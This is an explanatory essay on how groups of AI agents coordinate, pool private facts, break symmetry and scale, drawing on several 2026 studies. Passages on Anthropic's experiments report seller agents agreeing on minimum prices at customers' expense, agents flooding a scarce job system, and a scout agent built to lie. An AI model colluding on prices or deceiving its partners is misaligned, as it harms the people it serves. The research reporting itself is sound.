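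Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather enough information but fail to combine it. On the simplest tasks, for instance, DeepSeek teams earned 88% in partial credit but succeeded only 62% of the time. This evidence is indirect because partial credit measures the quality of the answers, not which facts each agent had received.

Copies of an AI can send each other a short report and keep the full record available, which people mostly can't do because nobody can search a colleague's memory. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, found that access to the original sources improved agents' decisions even when the agents were making the best use of the reports.

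### Facts that nobody mentions

An agent can ask for a table entry only if it knows it needs one. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a test, now called a hidden profile, in which group members do not know what they are missing. Everyone receives some facts in common, which favour a wrong choice, and each member also receives facts that nobody else has. Members can identify the right choice by combining these private facts.

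*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four people must choose where to evacuate. All four know that a bridge leads to a town with well-stocked hotels, and a tunnel to another town with shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill, where the only shelter is a school. One person knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. None of these private facts rules out a destination by itself, but together they leave only the hill, which people can still reach by road.

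Human groups often fail to pool what their members know. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, who found that groups discussed facts everyone already had much more than facts only some members had. Groups whose members each had only some of the facts were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

Li and colleagues gave three of these tasks to both people and GPT-4.1 agents.

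| | Before discussion | After discussion | With every fact from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap for the people and 31% for the agents. The agents reasoned better than the people when given all the facts, but they were worse at pooling facts. On a larger set of 65 tasks, groups built from 15 different models averaged 30.1%, while single agents with complete information averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups did best, at 67.1%.

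To find the cause, the researchers made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. This raised GPT-4.1's score on 18 tasks from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could combine the facts once somebody had mentioned them. Telling them to share everything was less effective, reaching 46.7% on the three original tasks. A simple procedure worked much better than that instruction, raising GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80.0% without telling the agents that their information differed. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then all of them weighed the evidence and voted.

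Full disclosure was practical because each agent had only a few facts. It would be much less practical for copies with millions of words of experience. Discussion may also help when every agent already has all the information. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) reports that with two of the models tested, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, agents that saw everything and discussed it did significantly better than a single agent that saw everything.

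In August 2026 Anthropic published a similar test of its own models. In 400 episodes per model, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or investments. Mythos 5 groups voted for the right option in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. Most models' groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option.

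The result for Mythos 5 suggests that this failure is not permanent, though even its groups scored about 15 points lower than a single agent. Its 85% is not directly comparable with the human 38.5%, because the tasks differed and people given every fact also made many mistakes.

### When to believe a lone source

Anthropic's companion test shows the danger of trusting individual members more, even in groups that tend to overlook private facts. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. The listener could catch the liar because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. When the fixed rate was higher, the Sonnet models' accuracy on routes fell to about 62%, while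 Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

In both tests, one source disagrees with the rest. The listener should believe that source in the hidden profile but not in the scouting test. Suppose that half of all lone dissenting reports are decisive facts and half are lies, and that an agent accepts any such report with probability *t*. It accepts the facts with probability *t* and rejects the lies with probability 1 − *t*, so it is right *t*/2 + (1 − *t*)/2 of the time, which is 50% for every value of *t*. Raising *t* makes the agent accept more facts, but it also makes it accept equally more lies.

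An agent can judge a dissenting report better by checking what it contradicts. The lying scout contradicts facts that other scouts have observed, whereas a group member who reports a decisive fact that nobody else had seen contradicts only the others' conclusion. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so the same model can improve at both. Human institutions make similar distinctions. Anthropic cites courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and notes that agents have no comparable institutions and no reputation to lose.

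Even copies of an AI that have no reason to lie to one another can be wrong or repeat a falsehood that an outsider planted. A copy that hears a claim must then decide whether to believe it, much as it would if the speaker might be lying.

### Guessing a flag from fragments

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied what happens to private evidence as a group grows. The researchers, from Harvard and NTT Research, hid a national flag and showed each agent a small, random piece of it. In the main experiment, all the agents were copies of GPT-4o. They talked in pairs, and each message named a country and gave a one-sentence reason. Each agent could remember the last eight messages it received.

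Accuracy was highest in groups of 16 and fell in larger ones because they split into camps more often, usually with one supporting the right country and another supporting a plausible rival. Depending on how one defines a split, it happened in 13–24% of runs with 4 agents, 18–45% with 16, and 57–60% with 128. The increase was gradual, with no sudden jump above 16 agents. Larger groups didn't lose accuracy by agreeing on the wrong country, which happened in roughly 30% of runs with 4 agents and none with 128.

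Pavlova and Tanaka explain the splits by how likely a group is to receive each kind of evidence. If a fraction *a* of the pieces of evidence are of one kind, the chance that none of *N* agents receives such a piece is (1 − *a*)ᴺ. If 20% of pieces clearly identify the right country and 5% seem to show a rival, the chance that no agent receives a piece is 0.8ᴺ for the first kind and 0.95ᴺ for the second.

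| Agents | Chance that nobody has a decisive piece | Chance that nobody has a misleading piece |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 81% |
| 16 | 3% | 44% |
| 64 | Below 0.1% | 4% |

Small groups often have no decisive evidence and may agree on a wrong answer by chance. Medium-sized groups usually have some decisive evidence, and often nobody is misled. Large groups almost always include agents with strong evidence for each country, who hold to their answer and keep persuading the uncertain agents around them. This explains the splits better than the fall in accuracy. In the researchers' simplest model, the average share of correct answers keeps rising with group size. They reproduced the peak in accuracy only after adding a bias in how uncertain agents choose and averaging over the evidence in the actual runs.

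Corrections also had less effect in larger groups. When the researchers gave an informative piece to one agent in eight, average accuracy improved by about 40 points in groups of 8 but only 17 in groups of 128.

The best level of reliance depended on how the agents communicated. When every agent could see all the others' current guesses, telling them to rely more on one another raised the share of correct answers from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, accuracy peaked at a fairly high level of reliance and then fell, because some agents depended too much on a partner who was wrong. Pavlova and Tanaka consider a divided group less dangerous than a unanimously wrong one, because some of its agents can still argue for the correct answer.

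The agents could describe their evidence but not hand it over, as is often true of people. Each piece covered one sixteenth of the flag, so the members of a large group often held most or all of it between them. Copies that could send one another the images might have put the flag together instead of arguing about it.

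## What happens when every part behaves alike

Copies that share a goal and all the relevant facts can still get in one another's way if they all do the same thing. If the ten copies with ten tasks to divide reason identically, all ten may pick the task that looks most urgent and leave the other nine undone. But identical reasoning would help if they had lost contact and needed to meet at one of ten places, because they would all go to the most obvious one.

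| How each copy chooses | Tasks covered, on average | Chance that all ten meet |
|---|---|---|
| By the same reasoning, from the same facts | 1 of 10 | 100% |
| At random | 6.5 of 10 | 1 in a billion |
| Copy 1 takes the first option, copy 2 the second, and so on | 10 of 10 | 0% |

No single habit works both when copies should act alike and when they should act differently, so they have to recognise which situation they are in. To act differently, they also need something that distinguishes one copy from another.

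Random choice is a poor way for copies to divide up tasks. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) proved that copies choosing with the same probabilities are most likely to make different choices when every option is equally likely. Even then, ten copies have only about a 1 in 2,800 chance of covering all ten tasks on the first attempt.

Physicists and economists have studied a repeated version of this problem, named after the cheap "paise" restaurants of Kolkata. Each evening, many workers choose among an equal number of restaurants without talking to one another. *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (2010) reports that random choice fills about 63% of the restaurants and that several seemingly cleverer rules fill fewer. Such rules can backfire because everyone follows them. If all the workers learn which restaurant was empty yesterday, for example, they may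 all go there today. The best rule in that study filled about 80%. Workers following it tended to return to the same restaurant, but were less likely to do so the more crowded it had been.

### Telling identical copies apart

Numbering the copies solves the problem at once if they also agree on the order of the tasks. Their similarity helps with this, because copies that reason alike will probably all think of the same order, such as alphabetical order.

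A shared list also works, as long as the copies use it one at a time. If two copies read it at the same moment, both will see that the same task is free and take it. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which lets only one process change the list at a time.

Copies that haven't been numbered can number themselves. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) describes a method in which each agent generates a random string of bits and broadcasts it, and the agents then line up in the order of their strings. With 20 bits each, the chance that any two of ten copies draw the same string is about 1 in 23,000. The bits should come from a proper random-number generator, because copies that try to think of a random number may well think of the same one.

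Yuan and colleagues tested how much a name helps language models coordinate. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B had ten steps to collect eight objects, such as coloured balls, without exchanging messages. In the dividing version, a copy got an object only if the other had not picked the same one. In the matching version, both had to pick the same object. The researchers told the copies to use the scene and their roles to work out who should take what. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.

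| What distinguished the copies | Success at dividing | Success at matching |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (temperature 0) | 0.7% | 100% |
| Nothing (temperature 1) | 11.3% | 100% |
| The names "A0" and "A1" (temperature 0) | 92.7% | 100% |
| The names "Leader" and "Follower" (temperature 0) | 100% | 100% |

The names helped only when the copies reasoned from them. When copies called Leader and Follower took whatever action seemed most useful, they succeeded at matching in 96.7% of episodes but at dividing in only 40.7%. Copies that tried to predict each other did better at dividing (72.7%), but their predictions in that task were right only about 30% of the time. If each copy expects the other to take the red ball and so picks the blue one, both predictions are wrong and the copies collide.

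In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast when 13 models each played a set of games once against a copy of themselves. They scored the results from −1 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard game-theoretic benchmark for players who choose independently. Several small open models did well in games that rewarded matching choices but scored below −0.5 in games where both players gained by choosing differently.

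OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that rewarded players for making different choices. Two players who follow exactly the same rule can hardly beat random choice in such a game, so something must have distinguished the copies, possibly their positions as Player 1 and Player 2.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily help when nothing distinguishes the copies. In a test described in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), a Gemini agent recognised that any rule for coordinating would be arbitrary, but adopted one anyway and called it natural. Some smaller models coordinated worse when they reasoned more, because the agents more often assumed a shared convention that didn't exist.

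### Agreement without a reason to agree

The largest groups of agents to reach agreement without a leader did so on a matching problem. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, Science Advances, 2026) studied ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Agents chose between two meaningless options, with no reward for agreeing. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the procedure. Half the agents started with each option. A program then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what every other agent currently supported, and asked it which option to support. The agents had no memory of earlier choices. The researchers named the options with arbitrary letters because models strongly prefer "yes" to "no".

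Most of the models tended to follow the majority, and one formula described how strongly:

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)]

*P* is the probability that an agent supports the first option, and *m* is that option's lead as a share of the group. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the others. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option and 20 the second, so *m* is 0.2. With a β of 0, the next agent ignores the majority and picks the first option half the time. With a β of 1 it does so 60% of the time, and with a β of 3, 77%. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet align. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception, since it leaned somewhat against the majority when the group was almost evenly split.

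The formula also helps explain why large groups fail to agree. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent will disagree with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is 1.8% if β is 2. At any time, a group of 30 will then have an average of about 0.5 dissenters, so it will often be unanimous. A group of 1,000 will have about 18 and will almost never be unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues calculated that, for a group to agree, β has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models, β also fell as the group grew. A model's limit is the group size at which its β drops below this threshold.

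They estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet they found no limit in groups of up to 1,000, the largest they tried. More capable models generally had higher limits. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures probably understate what current models could do.

The paper's title makes a weak comparison with people. It uses Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain about 150 to 200 stable relationships. The study did not test people on the same task, and a thousand people who could all see a running tally might also settle on one option.

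Agreeing is also only a small part of working together. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo is quoted calling majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself", and he said it does not show how agents divide work. If agents followed the majority when choosing among ten tasks, they would all end up on the same task.

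Following the majority can also spread mistakes. Dolan describes two later studies by members of the same team. In one, models that answered simple visual questions perfectly when alone began to give wrong answers after learning that a group had chosen those answers. In the other, groups of 50 agents sometimes settled on positions contrary to their members' own leanings. A few stubborn agents could change the whole group's position, and the change lasted even after the researchers removed those agents.

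### The same choice at the same time

In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic saw agents make the same choices with no one to copy. When 30 agents started work on a shared programming project at the same moment, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work within the project) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a program that draws images by simulating light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could have talked to one another first, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

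Duplicate names and stories are mostly a nuisance, but similar behaviour does more damage when agents share something scarce. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. People who each wanted their own job done would have had the same reason to do this, so it is partly an ordinary collective action problem. But a human crowd would probably include some people who gave up or never thought of writing such a program. Anthropic reports no comparison with people or with mixed groups of models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the congestion came from similarity.

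In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all arrived at the same strategy. This led them to defect at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. Hofstadter's superrationality is supposed to prevent this outcome among agents that choose alike.

Similarity helped agents selling the same product, at their customers' expense. Anthropic put three to eight AI agents with identical costs in a market as sellers and gave each the goal of maximising its own profit. Suppose four sellers buy a product for $10 and sell it for $14, and 100 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Each seller gets 25 customers and earns $100. A seller that cuts its price to $13.99 gets all 100 customers and earns $399, so the others have to follow, and the price should fall towards $10. But when the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.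 When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. This isn't unique to AI, since human sellers also match prices they can see. But sellers that think alike need less time to find a price they will all accept.

Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

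### Diverse groups and able groups

Copies can also waste effort by getting stuck in the same place. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that supporters often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example, simplified here to two problem solvers, in which a problem has four possible solutions.

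| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 turns it into | Solver 2 turns it into |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A (stuck) |
| B | 0.50 | B (stuck) | C |
| C | 0.75 | D | C (stuck) |
| D | 1.00 | D | D |

Solver 1 does better alone, reaching an average value of 0.75 over the four starting points, against 0.69 for solver 2. But it can't improve on B, and neither can a hundred copies of it. Together, the two solvers can turn A into B, B into C and C into D, so they always reach the best solution. Hong and Page proved that, under assumptions like these, a randomly picked group can beat an equally large group of the best individual solvers.

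The mathematician Abigail Thompson called the theorem trivial and showed that it was false as originally stated, because it lacked a necessary assumption. Romaniega adds that most of the conclusion is already in the premises. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse and that some solver can always improve any solution except the best. The "best" group consists of copies of one solver, and the theorem assumes that copies add nothing, so a million Einsteins would achieve no more than one. Romaniega objects that they would divide up the work. The random group is large enough to include the best solver as well as the others. When Romaniega replaced some of these assumptions with ones he considers more realistic, ability beat diversity.

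The assumption about copies is partly true of language models, though it sounds odd for people. Copies can divide work, and their answers vary, so ten can do more than one can. But if a model has learned something false, its copies will tend to repeat it, and averaging their answers won't remove the error.

When AI models vote on an answer, replacing copies of one model with different, weaker models can make the vote more accurate, but only if their errors are different and they are accurate enough. Three copies that are each right 80% of the time, and always wrong on the same questions, are right 80% of the time when they vote. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Replacing two of the copies with models that are each right 70% of the time and err independently raises the vote's accuracy from 80% to 83%. If the replacements are each right only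 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 74%, which is worse than keeping the three copies.

### How much variety copies can regain

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) apply Hong and Page's argument to AI. They expect scientific breakthroughs to come from varied groups of agents, partly because uniform groups settle on an answer too early. For decades, most researchers blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, and only a few continued to suspect bacteria, which turned out to be the cause. Singer and Garzino Demo also think AI groups could disagree without the personal friction that makes varied human teams hard to run. Their case is theoretical and relies on Hong and Page's disputed theorem, although the history of ulcers is good evidence that a few dissenters can matter.

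A developer can make agents differ by raising the temperature, giving copies different perspectives (an economist's and a political theorist's, say), or using models with different training data or designs. The last probably creates the deepest differences. A model that critiques its own work usually has the same knowledge gaps it had when it did the work, so prompting it to play devil's advocate is a weak check.

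How well each method works depends on what the variety is for. Randomness did little to help Yuan and colleagues' unnamed copies divide the balls, but giving the copies different names made them almost perfect at it. Names don't give copies new knowledge, though, and more elaborate roles don't always help. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a fantasy game, the games were bad whether the prompt left the agents to organise themselves, told them which kinds of teams to form, or put one agent in charge as chief executive.

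Differences in what agents see can help or harm coordination. Yuan and colleagues showed one of the two copies the list of balls in reverse order. Copies that took the most useful action then started from opposite ends, which raised their success at dividing from 40.7% to 94.7% of episodes but lowered their success at matching from 96.7% to zero. Copies that reasoned from the scene and their roles still succeeded in more than 90% of episodes of each kind, often by sorting the balls alphabetically.

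Pairing different models helped less than changing how identical copies reasoned. When one Qwen copy was replaced with Google's Gemma 4 26B, agents that tried to predict their partner succeeded in 84% of episodes across dividing, matching and mixed tasks, up from 71%. Using a smaller Qwen model as the partner brought no significant improvement. Two identical copies that reasoned from the scene and their roles succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, so dividing up work doesn't require different models.

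Agents can also become less alike as they work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, to search 15 software projects for security flaws, and a forum where they could talk. They built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial market in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to how much they contribute. The agents gradually specialised in different roles, and in several tasks groups of limited agents beat a more powerful system working alone.

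Copies that specialise in this way gain different experience, but they keep any blind spots in their shared weights. Only a model with different training is likely to catch the resulting errors, and even that may help less than expected. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that different language models produce strikingly similar outputs, so a team of models from several companies may contain fewer independent opinions than members.

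## How output grows as parts are added

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everybody. A firm saves the cost of finding a supplier and agreeing a contract for each small job, so a larger firm should save more. He answered that managing people inside a firm also costs something, and that this cost rises as the firm grows. A firm stops growing when organising one more job internally would cost as much as buying it from someone else.

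Fred Brooks met the same limit while managing a large software project at IBM. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues, who fall further behind while they teach, and everyone has more people to keep informed. Five programmers make 10 pairs who may need to talk, and fifty make 1,225. Brooks also noted that some work can't be divided, just as a pregnancy takes nine months however many women are assigned to it.

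Copies of a model avoid some of these problems. A new copy starts with all the general skills of the others and only has to catch up on the project. But a group of copies has as many pairs to coordinate as a group of people the same size, and a copy that depends on another's result still has to wait for it. The group could coordinate better than people do and still reach a size beyond which adding more copies isn't worthwhile.

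### A model with one number for coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, estimate where that point might lie with an economic model that separates two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at a task such as coding or writing, and it sets how much each worker produces in a firm of a given size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In the paper's introductory example, a firm of *m* workers has

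output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1)

Here *L* is the firm's competence and *y* its coordination ability. The middle factor is the gain from dividing work more finely, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. The last factor accounts for workers building on what their colleagues produce, which multiplies output by (1 + *m*)^*y*, and having to split their attention among those colleagues, which divides output by 1 + *m*.

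If *y* is below 1, the drawbacks of growth eventually outweigh the benefits, and output per worker peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1. The table gives output per worker for firms with a competence of 1.8.

| Coordination ability (*y*) | 1 worker | 6 workers | 16 workers | 57 workers | 1,000 workers | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 5.2 | about 16 |
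| 0.97 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 8.4 | about 57 |
| 1.05 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 14.6 | unlimited |

The human programmers in the example have a *y* of 0.75. Twelve of them produce 59.5 units as two firms of six but only 57.2 as a single firm, so competition keeps them in two firms. Doubling their competence would double every figure in the first row without changing the best firm size. So an AI with superhuman skills but ordinary human coordination would still work most efficiently in small teams.

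When *y* is 1 or more, there is no best size. Imas and colleagues call workers with a *y* above 1 "supercooperative", because each one who joins raises the output of the rest by more than the extra demands on their attention reduce it. A larger firm then always beats a smaller one, and a big enough market ends up with one giant AI firm. Customer demand limits the firm's size. If coordination improves further, the firm can shrink, because fewer copies can supply the market.

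The paper attributes the human limit to finite attention and memory, knowledge that gets lost in summaries, and employees' interest in their own careers. Imas and colleagues think copies of a model might cross the threshold because they have identical weights, can hand over their complete working state, and can all pursue one objective. These advantages are less secure than they sound, because copies can be given conflicting instructions, as the Claude copies were, and long transcripts take time to read.

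Imas and colleagues admit that their formula is a little "ad hoc", and the best sizes of 6, 16 and 57 depend on it. The threshold at 1 also holds in their general model, where they assume only that output per worker has at most one peak and that, in very large firms, total output grows roughly as a power of the number of workers. Output per worker then grows without limit if the power is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. But this still assumes that a single power holds at every large size. A real group of copies might gain from its first hundred members and then be slowed down by its message traffic at ten thousand.

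Cleanly separating competence from coordination requires a stronger assumption, which the paper makes only for some of its results. An agent that understands the work better will probably also write clearer messages about it, so improving its competence would also improve its coordination.

Crossing the threshold would also matter less for groups of ordinary size than the word "unlimited" suggests. With a *y* of 0.97, a firm of 1,000 produces only about 6% less per worker than a firm of the ideal size. An AI with a *y* somewhat below 1 could therefore run very large groups with little loss of output per member.

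### The parallelisation exponent

In this model, a large firm's total output grows in proportion to *m*^*y*. Economists who study research use the same kind of exponent, the parallelisation exponent λ. They treat *N* people working at once as worth *N*^λ people working without any loss, so a λ of 1 means nothing is lost. They call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate or obstruct one another's work.

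| Agents | Effective number if λ = 0.5 | Effective number if λ = 0.7 | Effective number if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 10,000 |

The lower the exponent λ, the more agent-hours it takes to finish a job faster. Finishing in half the time takes four times as many agents if λ is 0.5, which doubles the total agent-hours. If λ is 0.7, it takes about 2.7 times as many agents and adds about 35% to the total.

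Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated λ for large groups, or swarms, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents working in parallel. The newsletter Understanding AI reports his range as 0.5 to 0.7 and quotes him as saying this is very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. On that estimate, 10,000 agents do the work of roughly 100 to 630.

A developer can measure such an exponent by comparing two uses of extra computing power, letting one agent reason for longer or having more agents reason at the same time. If doubling the number of agents improves a test score by half as much as doubling the length of one agent's reasoning, then four agents do as well as one agent that reasons for twice as long, which is what a λ of 0.5 means. Imas and colleagues cite Ord's post *Swarm scaling* (2026) for the finding that adding agents brings roughly half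 the gain of longer reasoning.

Ord has pointed out that the usual curves for longer reasoning stop too early to settle how it compares with using more agents. GPT-5.6 Sol can take in about a million tokens at once. An agent that reasons for longer than that has to replace its earlier thoughts with a summary, and Ord guesses that the extra reasoning then helps somewhat less. Larger swarms might become competitive at that length. However, ten agents that each reason for 900,000 tokens can't read all of one another's work either, so they also have to rely on summaries. Ord thinks the effect may be real but finds it hard to pin down.

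If shared weights and fast communication made copies much better at working together, their exponent would probably be well above the human one. Ord's estimate is therefore evidence against the claim for current systems, but it isn't conclusive, because the exponent depends on the task as well as the workers. Suppose a job has 100 steps that take an hour each, and 20 of them must happen one after another. No group can finish in under 20 hours, so even perfectly coordinated copies can be at most five times as fast as one agent. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. A fair comparison would give people and copies the same tasks.

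Even with equal exponents, AI systems could also outproduce human teams through numbers alone, without coordinating any better. With a λ of 0.6, a team of 100 produces as much as about 16 people working without loss, and a swarm of 10,000 produces as much as about 250. A company that can pay for the computers can start 10,000 copies in an afternoon, but it can't hire and train 10,000 experts in that time.

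### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics. The problem was whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. OpenAI's agents constructed a spinning vortex, driven by a smooth force, whose speed grows without bound. According to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the OpenAI researcher, 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens. Patel estimates that a person thinking full-time would need about 4,000 years to produce as much.

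That comes to 13 million tokens per agent. A single agent working at the same pace would have needed about 100 years to write all the swarm's tokens, but it could have matched the swarm's result with fewer. If Ord's exponent applied, one agent would have needed one to six years to do the same work. On those figures, OpenAI used between 16 and 100 times as many tokens as a lone agent would have needed, but got the proof in under four days. This calculation applies an estimate for one model to a different, unreleased model and to an enormous group of agents. Brown says in the interview that the science on scaling to this size isn't very good.

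Brown, who works on multi-agent systems, told Patel that agents working in parallel use computers less efficiently than one agent reasoning for longer, because none of them has all the context. But people don't want to wait three years for a single agent's answer.

He also credits the proof mainly to OpenAI having trained a very powerful model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent", Understanding AI quotes him as saying. He added that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, in which case the other 9,000 contributed almost nothing. OpenAI hadn't tested this because runs of this size cost so much.

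Work outside the company supports him. The night before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Levent Alpöge had solved three closely related but somewhat simpler problems. According to Understanding AI's account of the dispute that followed, both teams used the same broad approach. Buckmaster wrote that a mathematician and a language model could now do all this work in a month. Without 10,000 agents, two people with a good model had come close to the full result but had not reached it.

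Dividing credit by percentage can mislead, though, when a result depends on both the strength of the model and the number of copies. A weaker model might never have found the proof, however many copies were run, and a single copy of the strong model might have found it in 2028. The run is good evidence that paying for more copies can produce results faster, but poor evidence that a swarm could prove anything its members could not prove individually.

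### Speed or ability

The system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5 compared groups of agents of different sizes. Understanding AI reports that going from 1 agent to 10 brought the biggest improvement, and that the gains after that were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents far outperformed 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

A group's apparent advantage depends on what the experimenter holds constant. 100 agents look much better than 10 under a fixed deadline, but they may look worse under a fixed budget with no deadline, because they spend ten times as much per hour. Imas and colleagues note that Ord's exponent leaves out the value of finishing sooner, so it probably understates what a swarm is worth to a business.

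The futurist Ramez Naam generalizes from results like these in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026). He argues that more agents solve many problems faster, but that on harder problems the benefit of adding them shrinks extremely quickly and may stop altogether. He thinks forecasts in which millions or billions of copies improve AI at an explosive rate assume far larger gains from parallel work than anyone has measured. He concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing the work could change his conclusion.

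The main evidence on the other side is a paper that researchers from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, released on 17 September 2026. According to Understanding AI, teams of agents scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team ever finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

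Memory limits are one possible explanation. Even with unlimited time, a single agent can keep only so much work in view, so it has to rely on summaries of its earlier reasoning. A team can divide the job so that each member keeps one part in view in full detail. Checkable progress would help here too, because a member could build on a colleague's result that had passed its test without reading how the colleague reached it. The paper covers only a few benchmarks, so it is unclear how often a team can do what a single agent could not do even with unlimited time.

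The distinction between speed and ability may matter less in AI research than elsewhere, because a swarm that runs experiments on training methods could make the next model more intelligent without becoming more intelligent itself. Brown doubts that swarms will make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, since experiments still take time to finish, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, threefold would be the maximum if a third of the work had to happen in sequence.

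### Searching for flaws and building a game

How much agents gain from working together also depends on what counts as success. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates swarms of agents on tasks whose steps can start only after the steps they build on are finished. He scores each run both by the share of all steps completed and by the value of the best step reached. The first score fits tasks like a search for software flaws, where each new flaw counts. The second is closer to a search for a single proof, where a thousand partial attempts may be worth nothing.

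Anthropic also used the search for security flaws, in which its 45 agents came to specialise, to test whether communication helps. It compared them with agents that worked independently, each on an assigned section of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the communicating agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21.

Most of the difference between the communicating agents' 266 flaws and the independent agents' 21 comes from how many tokens they used and where they could look. The communicating agents used 27 million tokens and the independent ones 6.5 million. Because the communicating agents found flaws at a roughly constant rate, they would have found about 64 with 6.5 million tokens. They could also look anywhere, while the independent agents were told to stay within each project's core code. About half of the 266 flaws were outside the core code, so only about 32 of the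 64 should be compared with the 21. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in cost per flaw within the core code.

The swarm's advantage may have come from its freedom to choose where to look. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done as well, but the experiment did not include any. The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. The choice of model also made a large difference, as a communicating swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws.

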